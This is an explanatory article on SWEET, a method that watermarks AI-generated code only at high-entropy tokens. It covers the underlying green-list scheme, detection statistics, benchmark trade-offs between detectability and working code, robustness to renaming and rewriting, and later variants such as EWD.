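# SWEET: watermarking AI-generated code at its high-entropy tokens

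## Why does an ordinary text watermark work badly on code?

A watermark is a statistical mark hidden in a language model's output so that a detector can later recognise the output as machine-made. Watermarks that work well on prose tend either to break programs or to become undetectable in them, because code leaves the model little freedom over what comes next. SWEET (Selective WatErmarking via Entropy Thresholding) therefore marks only the places where the model is uncertain. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method at Seoul National University and NAVER AI Lab, and was presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in August 2024.

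Lee and colleagues were concerned with licensing disputes, plagiarism and malware. The EU AI Act now also requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, as OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explains. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reported that the company's marking in the EU will extend to code. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to watermarking all text from its newer models, including in its programming tool, Claude Code. Without a watermark, detectors that rely on style do little better than chance on short Python programs.

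### Tokens, logits and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

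Here lₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of the exponential, adding a fixed amount to a logit multiplies that token's weight by a fixed factor; adding 2 multiplies it by e², or about 7.4. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at a given step:

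H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A watermark works by nudging the model's choice of tokens, so it needs positions where more than one token is likely. In a Python loop that begins "for i", the next token is almost certainly "in", which leaves hardly any choice to nudge. If "in" has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06, using natural logarithms. The entropy can be much higher where the program needs a name for a new variable. If "total", "result", "count" and "answer" each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, about 1.39.

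### The green-list watermark

SWEET extends a watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed at the University of Maryland for text in general. Later papers mostly call it KGW, after its first three authors. For each new token it goes through these steps:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A hash function, which turns an input into a repeatable but random-looking number, converts the previous token into the seed for a random number generator.
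3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws the next token.

The previous token fixes the seed, so anyone who has the hash function and the generator can rebuild the same lists afterwards. This makes detection cheap. The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt; it goes through the text, rebuilds the list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. A person who has never seen the lists will hit green with roughly a share γ of their tokens. A marked text should do so more often, and the z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

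z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

N is the number of tokens in the text and G is the number of green ones. In one of the paper's examples, a marked text of 36 tokens has 28 green ones. With γ at 0.25, an unmarked text of that length should have about 9. The marked text's z-score is about 7.3 (the paper prints 7.4), which would almost never happen by chance. A detector that flags only texts scoring above 4 should, in theory, wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

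Kirchenbauer and colleagues started with a stricter rule that banned red tokens. But "Obama" is sometimes on the red list right after "Barack", and then the model cannot finish the name. Adding δ instead steers open choices and mostly leaves obvious ones unchanged. On news-like passages of about 200 tokens, with γ at 0.5, δ at 2 and a detection threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4% of marked passages and flagged no human text.

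### Too strong or too weak

The same paper warned early on about code, using a short C-style loop as its example: `for(i=0;i<n;i++) sum+=array[i]`. The first few tokens largely determine the rest. People and models will therefore write the same line, so a detector can't tell them apart, and a watermark that forces a different token will probably make the line worse. Such a change is riskier in code than in an essay, because one wrong token can stop the whole program from working.

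Under the gentle rule, a near-certain token stays the most likely choice even when it is red, but only up to a point. The table below uses the KGW formula to give the chance that the model still writes its preferred token in the worst case, where that token is red and all the others are green.

| Probability before marking | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
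| 99% | 97.3% | 93.1% | 64.5% |
| 70% | 46.2% | 24.0% | 4.1% |

Programs are most at risk in the 70% row, where the model's top token is clearly ahead and usually correct, but a moderate bias is enough to displace it. The risk in the 99% row is small for each token, but it adds up because a program contains many such tokens.

Lee and colleagues show a real example from problem 4 of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The task is to compute the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers, which is their average distance from the mean. After "return", the model's top-scoring token was "sum", as in the human-written solution. KGW's random split had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean". The paper reports a syntax error. Even if the code had run, it would have failed the tests if it returned the mean instead of the deviation.

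Lowering δ protects the program but weakens the watermark. A token that the model was going to write anyway is green with probability γ, as in human code, so it adds one to N but, on average, nothing to the surplus of green tokens. Suppose a program has 57 tokens, of which 42 are forced in this way and 15 are open choices, with half the probability on green tokens before marking. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, about 88% of the open choices are green. This gives roughly 13 green tokens from the open choices and 21 from the forced ones, for a total of 34, compared with 28.5 expected by chance. The z-score is only about 1.5, and lowering δ to 1 reduces it to about 0.9.

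The figure of 57 tokens is realistic because it is the average length of the human-written solutions in the three main benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used. Short length also makes a watermark harder to detect, since for a given share of green tokens the z-score grows with the square root of the length. To reach a score of 4 with γ at 0.5, a text of 200 tokens needs 129 green ones, or about 64%, while a program of 57 tokens needs 44, or 77%. A typical solution therefore needs a higher share of green tokens than a news article does, but has fewer places to put them.

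Some of this difficulty would remain under any watermark, because a completely fixed token leaves no choice in which to hide a signal. Cryptographers have met the same problem in a different family of schemes, which make a model's marked output computationally indistinguishable from its unmarked output. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) points out that earlier schemes of this kind that survive widespread editing need many high-entropy tokens, and that the required entropy grows with the size of the vocabulary. The paper's own construction needs only a constant fraction of tokens to have one bit of entropy each, as much as a fair coin toss, but its main guarantee covers random substitutions and not edits by someone trying to remove the mark.

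### Measuring the trade-off

A watermark for code must be detectable and leave the programs working. Lee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on three sets of Python problems, each with human-written solutions and automatic tests.

- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
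- MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short tasks for entry-level programmers with three tests each; 500 of them form the test set.
- DS-1000, from Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, has 1,000 data-science problems based on questions from the programming forum StackOverflow, and its reference solutions average only 3.6 lines.

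Researchers measure how often generated code works with pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes the tests. One attempt per problem would give a noisy estimate, so they generate several programs for each problem, take the fraction that pass, and average over the problems. Lee and colleagues generated 40 programs per problem on HumanEval and DS-1000, and 20 on MBPP.

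The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked programs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written programs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the z-score threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Lee and colleagues report the TPR with the FPR held below 5%, a far looser standard than the 3 in 100,000 above. HumanEval has 164 problems with one human solution each, so a 5% limit allows eight false positives. They also report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random marked program above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

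KGW's watermark is much harder to detect in code than in prose. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on both with the same settings, a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 2. At a 1% false positive rate, the standard detector caught 98.5% of watermarked news passages and every watermarked basketball report, but only 33.1% of watermarked programs on HumanEval and 11.5% on MBPP. At a 5% false positive rate, it still caught only 41.4% on HumanEval and 34.8% on MBPP.

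The comparison is not quite fair, because the prose samples ran to about 200 tokens while a program could have as few as 15. To remove the effect of length, Lu and colleagues did a calculation in the same paper for a 200-token text with the low entropy they had seen in their data. They estimated that KGW would produce about 107 green tokens, where chance alone gives 100. Even a lenient threshold of z = 2 requires more than 114, so the detector would miss about 84% of such texts. The true miss rate could well be smaller, because the estimate starts from a lower bound on the number of green tokens. Still, a surplus of seven green tokens is very small for a text as long as the news passages that KGW marks so reliably.

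## How does SWEET choose which tokens to mark, and how is the mark found?

Most tokens in a low-entropy text have little chance of carrying the mark. SWEET therefore applies the mark during generation only at positions where the entropy is above a fixed threshold, τ, and the detector uses the same rule to choose which tokens to count.

### Writing the code

Lee and colleagues add a single decision to the KGW procedure. For each new token, SWEET goes through these steps:

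1. The model computes its logits and probabilities as usual.
2. The software computes the entropy H of those probabilities.
3. If H is above τ, the software builds the green list and adds δ to its logits, just as KGW does.
4. If H is at or below τ, it leaves the logits as they are.
5. The software draws the next token.

After "import numpy as", for example, the next token is almost certainly "np". *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy there at 0.048. With τ at 0.6, SWEET would leave that token unmarked, whichever list "np" was on. Underscores, dots, colons, brackets, spaces and line breaks are near the top of the same paper's ranking of tokens that most often count as low-entropy in code.

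SWEET measures entropy before adding any bias, so the value depends only on the model and the preceding text, not on which token the model then chooses. A detector with the same model and text can recompute the entropy without knowing δ, the size of the bias.

SWEET is effectively KGW when the entropy threshold is zero, and it marks nothing when the threshold reaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size (about 10.8 for 50,000 tokens). Lee and colleagues mostly tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2.

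How much protection this gives depends on the entropy threshold, τ. Programs are most at risk at positions like one where the top token has a probability of 70%. If one other token has the remaining 30%, the entropy is about 0.61, so SWEET marks the position when τ is 0.6 but not when it is 0.9. If three other tokens have 10% each, the entropy is about 0.94, and SWEET marks the position at either threshold. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of whether another token would work equally well. It can be high because several names would work or because the model predicts the correct token poorly, and SWEET doesn't distinguish between these cases.

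### Finding the mark

The detector starts with a finished program. It runs the model on the prompt followed by the program, and so recovers the probabilities that the model had at each position when it wrote the code. This takes only one pass, because all the tokens are already there. The detector then discards every position with an entropy at or below τ, rebuilds the green list at each remaining position, and computes

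z = (Gₕ − γNₕ) / √(Nₕγ(1 − γ))

Nₕ is the number of tokens whose entropy is above the threshold, and Gₕ is the number of those that are green. The score is KGW's z-score computed over only these Nₕ tokens.

The earlier 57-token program, which has 15 open choices and a z-score of about 1.5, shows why this helps. If the threshold perfectly separates the open choices from the forced tokens, SWEET's detector counts only the 15 open choices. About 13.2 of them are green, compared with 7.5 expected by chance. The surplus is 5.7 green tokens whether or not the forced tokens are counted, but excluding them lowers the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, from 3.8 to 1.9. This raises z to about 2.9.

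In theory, this doesn't cause more false alarms, because the green share of human code is about γ at high-entropy positions, as it is elsewhere. For a detection threshold of z = 2, Lu and colleagues calculate a false positive rate of 2.28% for both KGW and SWEET, and Gu and colleagues point out that the choice of τ does not affect this rate. These calculations treat the number of green tokens as normally distributed, which becomes less accurate as the number of counted tokens falls. With 24 counted tokens and γ at 0.5, a program needs 17 green ones to score above 2, and the exact probability of that happening by chance is 3.2%. Setting the detection threshold by testing real human code is therefore safer.

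### Theorem 1

Discarding tokens has a cost as well, because a smaller sample is weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the trade is worthwhile. It uses spike entropy, a measure that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced for their own proofs:

S = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + m pₖ), where m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

Like ordinary entropy, S is lowest when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, S ranges from about 0.57 to almost 1.

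Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved that a token written under their watermark is green with probability at least αγS, where α = e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). For a completely certain token, αS equals 1, so the guaranteed probability is γ, the same as chance. The quantity αS − 1 therefore shows how much a position is guaranteed to add to the surplus of green tokens, which is zero when the token is completely certain.

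Replacing the actual number of green tokens with this guaranteed minimum gives a lower bound on z for each detector:

- KGW: z ≥ √N × γ(αS̄ − 1) / √(γ(1 − γ))
- SWEET: z ≥ √Nₕ × γ(αS̄ₕ − 1) / √(γ(1 − γ))

S̄ is the mean spike entropy of all N tokens, and S̄ₕ is the mean for the Nₕ tokens above the threshold. Raising the threshold makes √Nₕ smaller but αS̄ₕ − 1 larger. According to the theorem, SWEET's bound is at least as high as KGW's if the discarded share of the tokens satisfies

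(N − Nₕ) / N ≤ 1 − ((αS̄ − 1) / (αS̄ₕ − 1))²

If the kept tokens have, on average, twice the guaranteed surplus of the text as a whole, the fraction in brackets is one half, and the detector can discard up to 75% of the tokens. If the kept tokens average barely more surplus than the rest, it can discard very few. The detector can always safely discard completely forced tokens.

The theorem compares two lower bounds on z-scores, and the actual scores can be well above them, so a higher bound does not guarantee a higher score. The theorem also sorts tokens by spike entropy, while SWEET's working algorithm uses ordinary (Shannon) entropy. The two measures generally rise and fall together, but they don't always rank sets of probabilities in the same order, so the proof does not strictly apply to the software that Lee and colleagues tested.

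### A worked example with 200 tokens

Lu and colleagues calculate these bounds for a 200-token text, assuming a γ of 0.5, a δ of 2 and a mean spike entropy of 0.608, well below the 0.807 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured in news text. KGW watermarks every token in the text, so the calculation uses only SWEET's detection step. A spike entropy threshold of 0.695 leaves about 24 tokens to score.

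| | KGW's detector | SWEET's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens counted | 200 | about 24 |
| Mean spike entropy | 0.608 | 0.82 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 100 | about 12 |
| Lower bound on green tokens | 107.1 | 17.5 |
| Lower bound on z | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Calculated miss rate at z = 2 | 84.1% | 41.7% |

SWEET's detector loses some signal, since the guaranteed surplus falls from 7.1 green tokens to 5.4. But the standard deviation falls much further, from 7.1 to about 2.5, so the bound on z more than doubles. The theorem's condition holds comfortably because the detector discards 88% of the tokens and, with these figures, could discard up to 97%.

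The miss rates of 84.1% and 41.7% are pessimistic estimates because both rest on a lower bound for the number of green tokens, though Lu and colleagues write that the rates exceed these figures.

### Setting the threshold

Lee and colleagues varied the entropy threshold τ on all three Python benchmarks with γ at 0.25 and δ at 3. As τ rose, pass@1 climbed towards the level of unmarked code because SWEET biased fewer tokens. The AUROC rose at first and then fell. A moderate threshold excludes mostly forced tokens, but a high one also excludes useful tokens and leaves too few to detect the mark reliably. Even if every counted token is green, z can't exceed √(Nₕ(1 − γ)/γ), which is 3 when γ is 0.5 and nine tokens are left.

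Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CATMark*, found the same pattern with a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The model wrote a solution to each problem and then commented on the solution line by line, with γ set to 0.5 and δ to 2. The TPR figures are for a false positive rate below 5%.

| Threshold | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval TPR | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (KGW) | 74.4% | 21.3% | 50.5% | 10.4% |
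| τ = 0.6 | 81.1% | 67.7% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| τ = 1.2 | 82.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% | 33.4% |

Raising the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the share of working programs by about one percentage point or less, but lowered the true positive rate (TPR) by 24 points on HumanEval and 32 on MBPP. The TPR fell less for answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow, from 99.4% to 93.0%.

A developer could find a good threshold by generating and testing thousands of programs at each setting. Lee and colleagues suggest a cheaper way, which takes only one pass of the model over existing code. They ran StarCoder, the code model in most of their experiments, on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a large code corpus. At each position they recorded the entropy and the chance that a marked token would be green, averaged over 500 random splits of the vocabulary. From these two numbers they estimated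 how z would change with the threshold. For a text of fixed length, z is proportional to

√(share of tokens kept) × (average green share among them − γ)

The estimate peaked at thresholds between 0.82 and 0.87. The best thresholds on the benchmarks lay between about 0.3 and 0.9, so the authors recommend starting a search from their result. The paper's final formula leaves out the square root, which is probably a misprint. Without the square root, the score could only fall as the threshold rose, so it would have no peak.

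A threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. StarCoder-Instruct, a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions, has much lower entropy in its next-token predictions than the original, so Lee and colleagues had to search for its threshold between 0.01 and 0.2. They list threshold tuning among SWEET's limitations. Gu and colleagues object to any fixed threshold because programs from the same model also differ in entropy.

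### Detection without the prompt or the original model

SWEET's detector, unlike KGW's, needs the model and, ideally, the prompt, because the model computes the entropy at each position from everything before it. With the wrong context, the detector may discard a marked token and lose some of the signal, or count an unmarked one and add noise. Both mistakes tend to lower the score of marked code, but they shouldn't make human code look marked.

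Someone who finds a program online usually won't know the prompt that produced it, though a teacher checking homework may. To test detection without the original prompt, Lee and colleagues replaced the real HumanEval prompts with five generic ones, such as the opening line of a function called "solution", and averaged the five z-scores. The AUROC fell, but SWEET still offered a better trade-off between detection and working code than KGW at each of the four values of τ.

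Lu and colleagues found a larger loss on MBPP with a single generic prompt. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed programs and false alarms. At a 5% false positive rate, F1 for SWEET's detector fell from 0.765 with the real prompt to 0.580 without it. KGW's detector scored 0.498, so SWEET's lost more than two-thirds of its lead. If the test had equal numbers of marked and human programs, SWEET's detector caught about 65% of marked programs with the prompt and 43% without it, while KGW's caught 35%.

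A smaller model can replace the original during detection. Lee and colleagues generated code with LLaMA2-13B, a general-purpose model from Meta, and computed the entropies with the 7B version, which has about half as many parameters. They describe the loss in detection performance as insignificant, and SWEET still did better than KGW. They suggest this worked because both models learned from the same data.

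Gu and colleagues tested even smaller models. They marked HumanEval code with KGW and ran SWEET's detector with smaller versions of the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder. With a 3-billion-parameter version, the detector caught 72.2% of marked programs at a false positive rate below 5%. With a 1-billion-parameter version, it caught 61.5%, fewer than the 65.2% that KGW's own detector caught without a model, although SWEET's detector still had a slightly higher AUROC (0.925 against 0.904).

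Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking*, tested a more restricted version of SWEET, which used a fixed window of context in place of the original model and the full text. At the two thresholds they tried, its AUROC was 0.71 and 0.76 on HumanEval, where KGW scored 0.70, and about 0.77 on MBPP, where KGW scored 0.76. They did not also run the full version of SWEET, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the weakness came from the missing context.

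The extra computing time is modest. Lu and colleagues measured 0.083 seconds per 200-token text for SWEET's detector and 0.039 for KGW's, while generating the text took about 9.5 seconds. Gu and colleagues found that SWEET roughly doubled the time, from 56 to 111 seconds for the HumanEval benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap on texts of more than 550 tokens, with SWEET taking 0.99 seconds and KGW 0.84.

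Access to the model is a bigger obstacle than time. Gu and colleagues warn that a company risks leaking its original model if it gives it to outside checkers. The owner of a closed model would have to run the detector itself or give checkers a smaller substitute, unless it chose a later watermark that can be detected without the original model.

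## How well does SWEET detect code, and does the mark survive editing?

In Lee and colleagues' tests, SWEET's detector recognised more marked programs than KGW's, and more of SWEET's programs worked. Neither watermark survived editing well. Renaming every variable removed much of SWEET's signal, and in a later study automated rewriting removed nearly all of it.

### How Lee and colleagues picked their results

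Most of the tests used StarCoder on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but breaks more programs, so comparing KGW and SWEET at a single setting would be misleading. Lee and colleagues ran KGW with 15 combinations of γ (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5) and δ (five values from 0.5 to 4). They ran SWEET with each of those combinations at four entropy thresholds, for a total of 60 settings.

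They then picked results from these runs in two ways. First, they allowed each method to lower pass@1 by about 10%, which means losing a tenth of the programs that would otherwise work, and compared how well the methods detected code. Second, they required an AUROC of at least 0.9 and compared how many programs still worked.

Settings were chosen and scored on the same problems, so the results are best cases for both SWEET and KGW. A company that fixed its setting in advance would probably do somewhat worse. SWEET also had four times as many settings to choose from. That may have widened its lead but doesn't account for it, because SWEET offered better trade-offs than KGW on all three benchmarks at each of the four thresholds taken alone. The detector also had the original prompt, and SWEET loses part of its lead without it.

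### Detection at a cost of about 10%

On HumanEval, SWEET reached an AUROC of 0.943 and KGW reached 0.822. With the false positive rate below 5%, SWEET's detector caught 83.5% of marked programs and KGW's caught 40.2%. At this setting, SWEET reduced the number of working programs by only 2.4%, which was less than the comparison allowed.

On MBPP, SWEET's AUROC was 0.873, while KGW's did not exceed 0.8. Both methods did worst on DS-1000, where SWEET scored 0.815 and KGW 0.627.

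Detection depends heavily on the length of the code. When Lee and colleagues scored only the opening tokens of each program, with γ at 0.25 and δ at 3, SWEET's AUROC on HumanEval and MBPP reached 1.0 once the text was longer than 70 tokens. No other method achieved this. But StarCoder's programs average only 59 tokens on HumanEval and 49 on MBPP, so many are too short to benefit. The perfect scores may also rest on small samples, because the test required only 20 programs of each kind at a given length.

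### Working programs at an AUROC of 0.9

SWEET's advantage is clearest when the watermark must be reliably detectable. On HumanEval, StarCoder's pass@1 was 33.4% without a watermark, 32.6% with SWEET and 25.3% with KGW. On DS-1000, its pass@1 fell from 26.3% to 18.8% with SWEET and to 8.6% with KGW. The table shows the share of working programs lost with each method, and includes results for other languages and for LLaMA2-13B.

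| Test | Loss with SWEET | Loss with KGW |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.4% | 24.3% |
| MBPP | 12.2% | 36.0% |
| DS-1000 | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| HumanEval in C++ | 1.4% | 11.9% (AUROC only 0.887) |
| HumanEval in Java | 28.3% | 69.8% |
| HumanEval with LLaMA2-13B | 10.4% | 46.8% |

SWEET loses fewer programs in every row, but it still loses more than a quarter on DS-1000 and in Java, a loss few users would accept in a coding assistant.

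Part of the reason may be that some high-entropy tokens affect what the program does. Lee and colleagues sorted the tokens in SWEET's HumanEval programs by type. As they raised the entropy threshold, reserved words such as "if" and "return" grew from 12% to 20% of the marked tokens. These words usually determine which steps a program carries out and in what order, so biasing the choice of token there is risky.

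*Marking Code Without Breaking It* (2026) takes this objection further, arguing that keywords often have the highest entropy and that marking by entropy therefore risks corrupting a program's logic. However, Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, found that names and literal values had higher average entropy than syntax tokens. The two findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues' syntax group also includes operators and punctuation, and a model can be very sure of the next bracket but quite unsure whether to write "for" or "while".

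### A watermark that leaves the probabilities alone

Lee and colleagues also tested EXP-EDIT, a watermark that uses a secret key to choose tokens without changing their probabilities on average. In principle, it should not make the code less likely to work. But it relies on uncertainty about the next token, as the green-list methods do, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.6 on the three Python benchmarks.

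The main tests left EXP-EDIT little randomness to use for its mark, because Lee and colleagues generated code at low temperatures, 0.2 for StarCoder and 0.1 for LLaMA2. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so at low values the model takes its top choice most of the time. When the temperature was raised to 1.0, EXP-EDIT's AUROC with LLaMA2 on HumanEval rose to 0.844, but pass@1 was only 7.1%, against 17.3% for unmarked code at the low temperature. Unmarked code at the high temperature scored 6.8%, so the drop was due to the temperature rather than the watermark.

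SWEET also outperformed KGW at a higher temperature of 0.8. Lee and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem at this setting and measured pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 programs passes. SWEET offered better trade-offs between pass@100 and AUROC, and the range of AUROC scores hardly changed from the lower temperature.

### Other languages and longer programs

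The C++ and Java tests use translated versions of HumanEval, with solutions that average about 100 tokens. In the comparison at a 10% loss in pass@1, SWEET detected 81.7% of marked C++ programs and KGW detected 60.4%. Their pass@1 scores were almost the same (26.2% and 25.9%).

The results on Java were mixed. SWEET had the higher AUROC (0.862 against 0.833), but KGW had the higher true positive rate (51.8% against 45.7%). KGW's higher rate may come from a stronger mark, since its setting lost 19% of the working Java programs while SWEET's lost 12%.

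Lee and colleagues tested longer code with ClassEval, a set of 100 tasks in which the model completes a whole Python class from a skeleton. The solutions average 352 tokens. SWEET reached an AUROC of 0.980 and detected 92% of marked classes, while KGW reached 0.939 and detected 84%. Given five attempts at each task, the model solved 14 tasks without a watermark, 13 with SWEET and 12 with KGW. Differences this small mean little, since the model solved 21 with EXP-EDIT, a watermark that shouldn't affect quality.

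The model in this test was StarCoder-Instruct, which needs very low entropy thresholds. The authors also tried values of δ as high as 20, which multiplies a green token's weight by almost 500 million and comes close to banning red tokens. Results on instruction-tuned models matter because coding assistants generally run on them. Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWaRL*, tested a small instruction-tuned model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family with γ fixed at 0.25 and δ at 3. SWEET cut pass@1 on HumanEval from 55.2% to 42.0%, with an AUROC of 0.798, and KGW cut it to 30.8%, with an AUROC of 0.771. Many more programs still worked with SWEET than with KGW, but SWEET was barely easier to detect, and neither method came near the best results that Lee and colleagues reported.

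### Detectors without a watermark

A detector that needed no watermark would avoid these drawbacks. Lee and colleagues tested several such detectors on unmarked code. Some score a text by how probable it is under the model. DetectGPT compares that probability with those of slightly altered versions of the text, and the commercial service GPTZero uses a trained classifier. On the three Python benchmarks, none had an AUROC above 0.6. On HumanEval and MBPP, they caught at most about a tenth of the machine-written programs.

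Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the length of the code and partly to its nature. The classifiers had probably seen few machine-written programs in training. DetectGPT needs alternative wordings that keep the meaning, but when the researchers had a model rewrite the code one line at a time, the result was usually identical to the original or broken.

Some of these detectors did much better on longer code. GPTZero was no better than chance in C++, with an AUROC of 0.486, but on the ClassEval classes it reached 0.885 and caught 80% of the machine-written ones. OpenAI's classifier stayed at 0.503 on the same classes. Better models have not made the task easier. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that detectors of this kind still struggle to tell machine-written code from human code.

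### What a 5% false positive rate means in use

Even a 5% false positive rate can produce many false accusations when few of the programs checked are marked. Suppose a university checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are marked and 900 are human-written, and the detector performs as SWEET's did on HumanEval. It would catch about 84 of the marked programs and wrongly flag up to 45 of the human ones, so up to about a third of its accusations would be false. At KGW's detection rate of 40.2%, more than half could be false. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs were marked, SWEET's detector would flag about 8 of them and up to 50 human programs.

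The risk of a false flag also grows with each program a person submits. A student who hands in 20 honestly written programs has a 64% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They may not be, because under a fixed secret key, a given token is always green or always red when it follows the same token. A programmer whose habitual phrasing happens to be green could therefore set off the detector repeatedly.

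A flag at this error rate justifies at most a closer look. Later comparisons often use a stricter limit of 1%, which allows only one false positive on HumanEval.

### Renaming the variables

These results are all for unedited code. Programmers routinely change generated code before using it, and renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't affect what the program does.

To test whether the watermark survives variable renaming, Lee and colleagues took 273 MBPP problems for which SWEET, KGW and EXP-EDIT had all produced code without syntax errors. They replaced a growing share of the variable names with random strings of two to five characters, and repeated the test with five random seeds. Every method's AUROC fell as the share rose. SWEET's remained the highest, but it dropped to about 0.8 when all variables were renamed.

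The paper's analysis of token types explains the drop. As the entropy threshold rose, names grew from 26% to 63% of the marked tokens, while line breaks and indentation almost disappeared. Biasing the choice of a name does little harm, but a later programmer can just as easily change the name. SWEET's rule for protecting correctness therefore puts the mark where editing is easiest, especially at higher thresholds.

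Changing a name also changes the green list for the next token, and it can shift the entropy at later positions and therefore which tokens are counted. The number of tokens may change too. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MATRIX* that a two-token name can become a five-token name.

Renaming can quickly weaken the signal. The earlier 57-token program had about 13.2 green tokens among its 15 open choices, for a z-score of 2.9. Suppose 8 of the 15 are names and someone changes them all. On average, half of the new names will be green, which leaves about 10.2 green tokens and a z-score of 1.4. If three of the other open choices come directly after a name, they too will have an even chance of being green, and the z-score drops to about 0.8. These figures assume that the detector still counts the same 15 positions.

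Later tests also found that renaming variables weakens detection. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that SWEET's AUROC fell as they renamed more variables across 974 MBPP programs, and in Nie and colleagues' test, SWEET's detector caught only about 21% of renamed programs. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that the detector also became markedly less effective when comments were deleted. Comments are close to ordinary prose and leave the model plenty of choice over which tokens to use.

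### Rewriting and forgery

*Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that automatically rewriting programs while keeping them working brought detection of SWEET, KGW and Google's SynthID-Text close to chance. SynthID-Text may be hard to detect in code even without editing, since *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) found its detection near chance on unedited code. The absence of a mark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a program.

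Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who learned the watermark's secret rules could forge the mark, and the detector would then attribute code to a model that didn't generate it.

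## How does SWEET compare with later watermarks?

Most later methods keep the green list and change one part of SWEET: how the detector counts tokens, how it obtains the entropy, or which tokens carry the mark. The evidence is strongest for the improvements in detection, because researchers can run several detectors on the same marked code. Comparisons between whole watermarks are less reliable because they depend heavily on the settings and nearly all come from the designers of a competing method.

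### Weighting tokens instead of discarding them

SWEET's detector treats a token just above the entropy threshold exactly like one far above it, and ignores a token just below. Lu and colleagues replaced this cut-off with a sliding scale. Their detector, EWD (Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection), gives each token a weight W that rises with its entropy, and computes

z′ = (Σ_green Wᵢ − γ Σ Wᵢ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ Wᵢ²)

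The first sum covers only the green tokens and the other two cover all tokens. The formula gives KGW's z-score if every weight is 1, and SWEET's if the weight is 1 for tokens above the entropy threshold and 0 for those below it. In EWD's main version, W is the token's spike entropy minus the minimum possible spike entropy, so a completely forced token has zero weight. This makes W proportional to αS − 1, the guaranteed surplus of green tokens that Theorem 1 relies on.

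Suppose SWEET's detector counts ten tokens, with γ at 0.5. Five have high entropy, and the watermark makes each of them green 90% of the time. The other five have entropy just above the threshold and are green 60% of the time. With equal weights, the expected z-score is about 1.6. Giving the second five a quarter of the weight raises it to 1.84. But raising the threshold to exclude them would give 1.79, so weighting may add little where SWEET's threshold is well chosen.

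Lu and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same code, which StarCoder had written with KGW's watermark. The table shows the share of watermarked programs that each detector caught.

| Detector | HumanEval, 1% FPR | HumanEval, 5% FPR | MBPP, 1% FPR | MBPP, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
| SWEET | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| EWD | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

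EWD's lead at the stricter limit is large on MBPP but only 1.1 percentage points on HumanEval, or about two programs in 164. EWD also doesn't require the user to search for a threshold, although it still needs the model and, ideally, the prompt. With a generic prompt on MBPP, EWD's F1 lead over SWEET's detector shrank from 0.065 to 0.020 at a 5% false positive rate.

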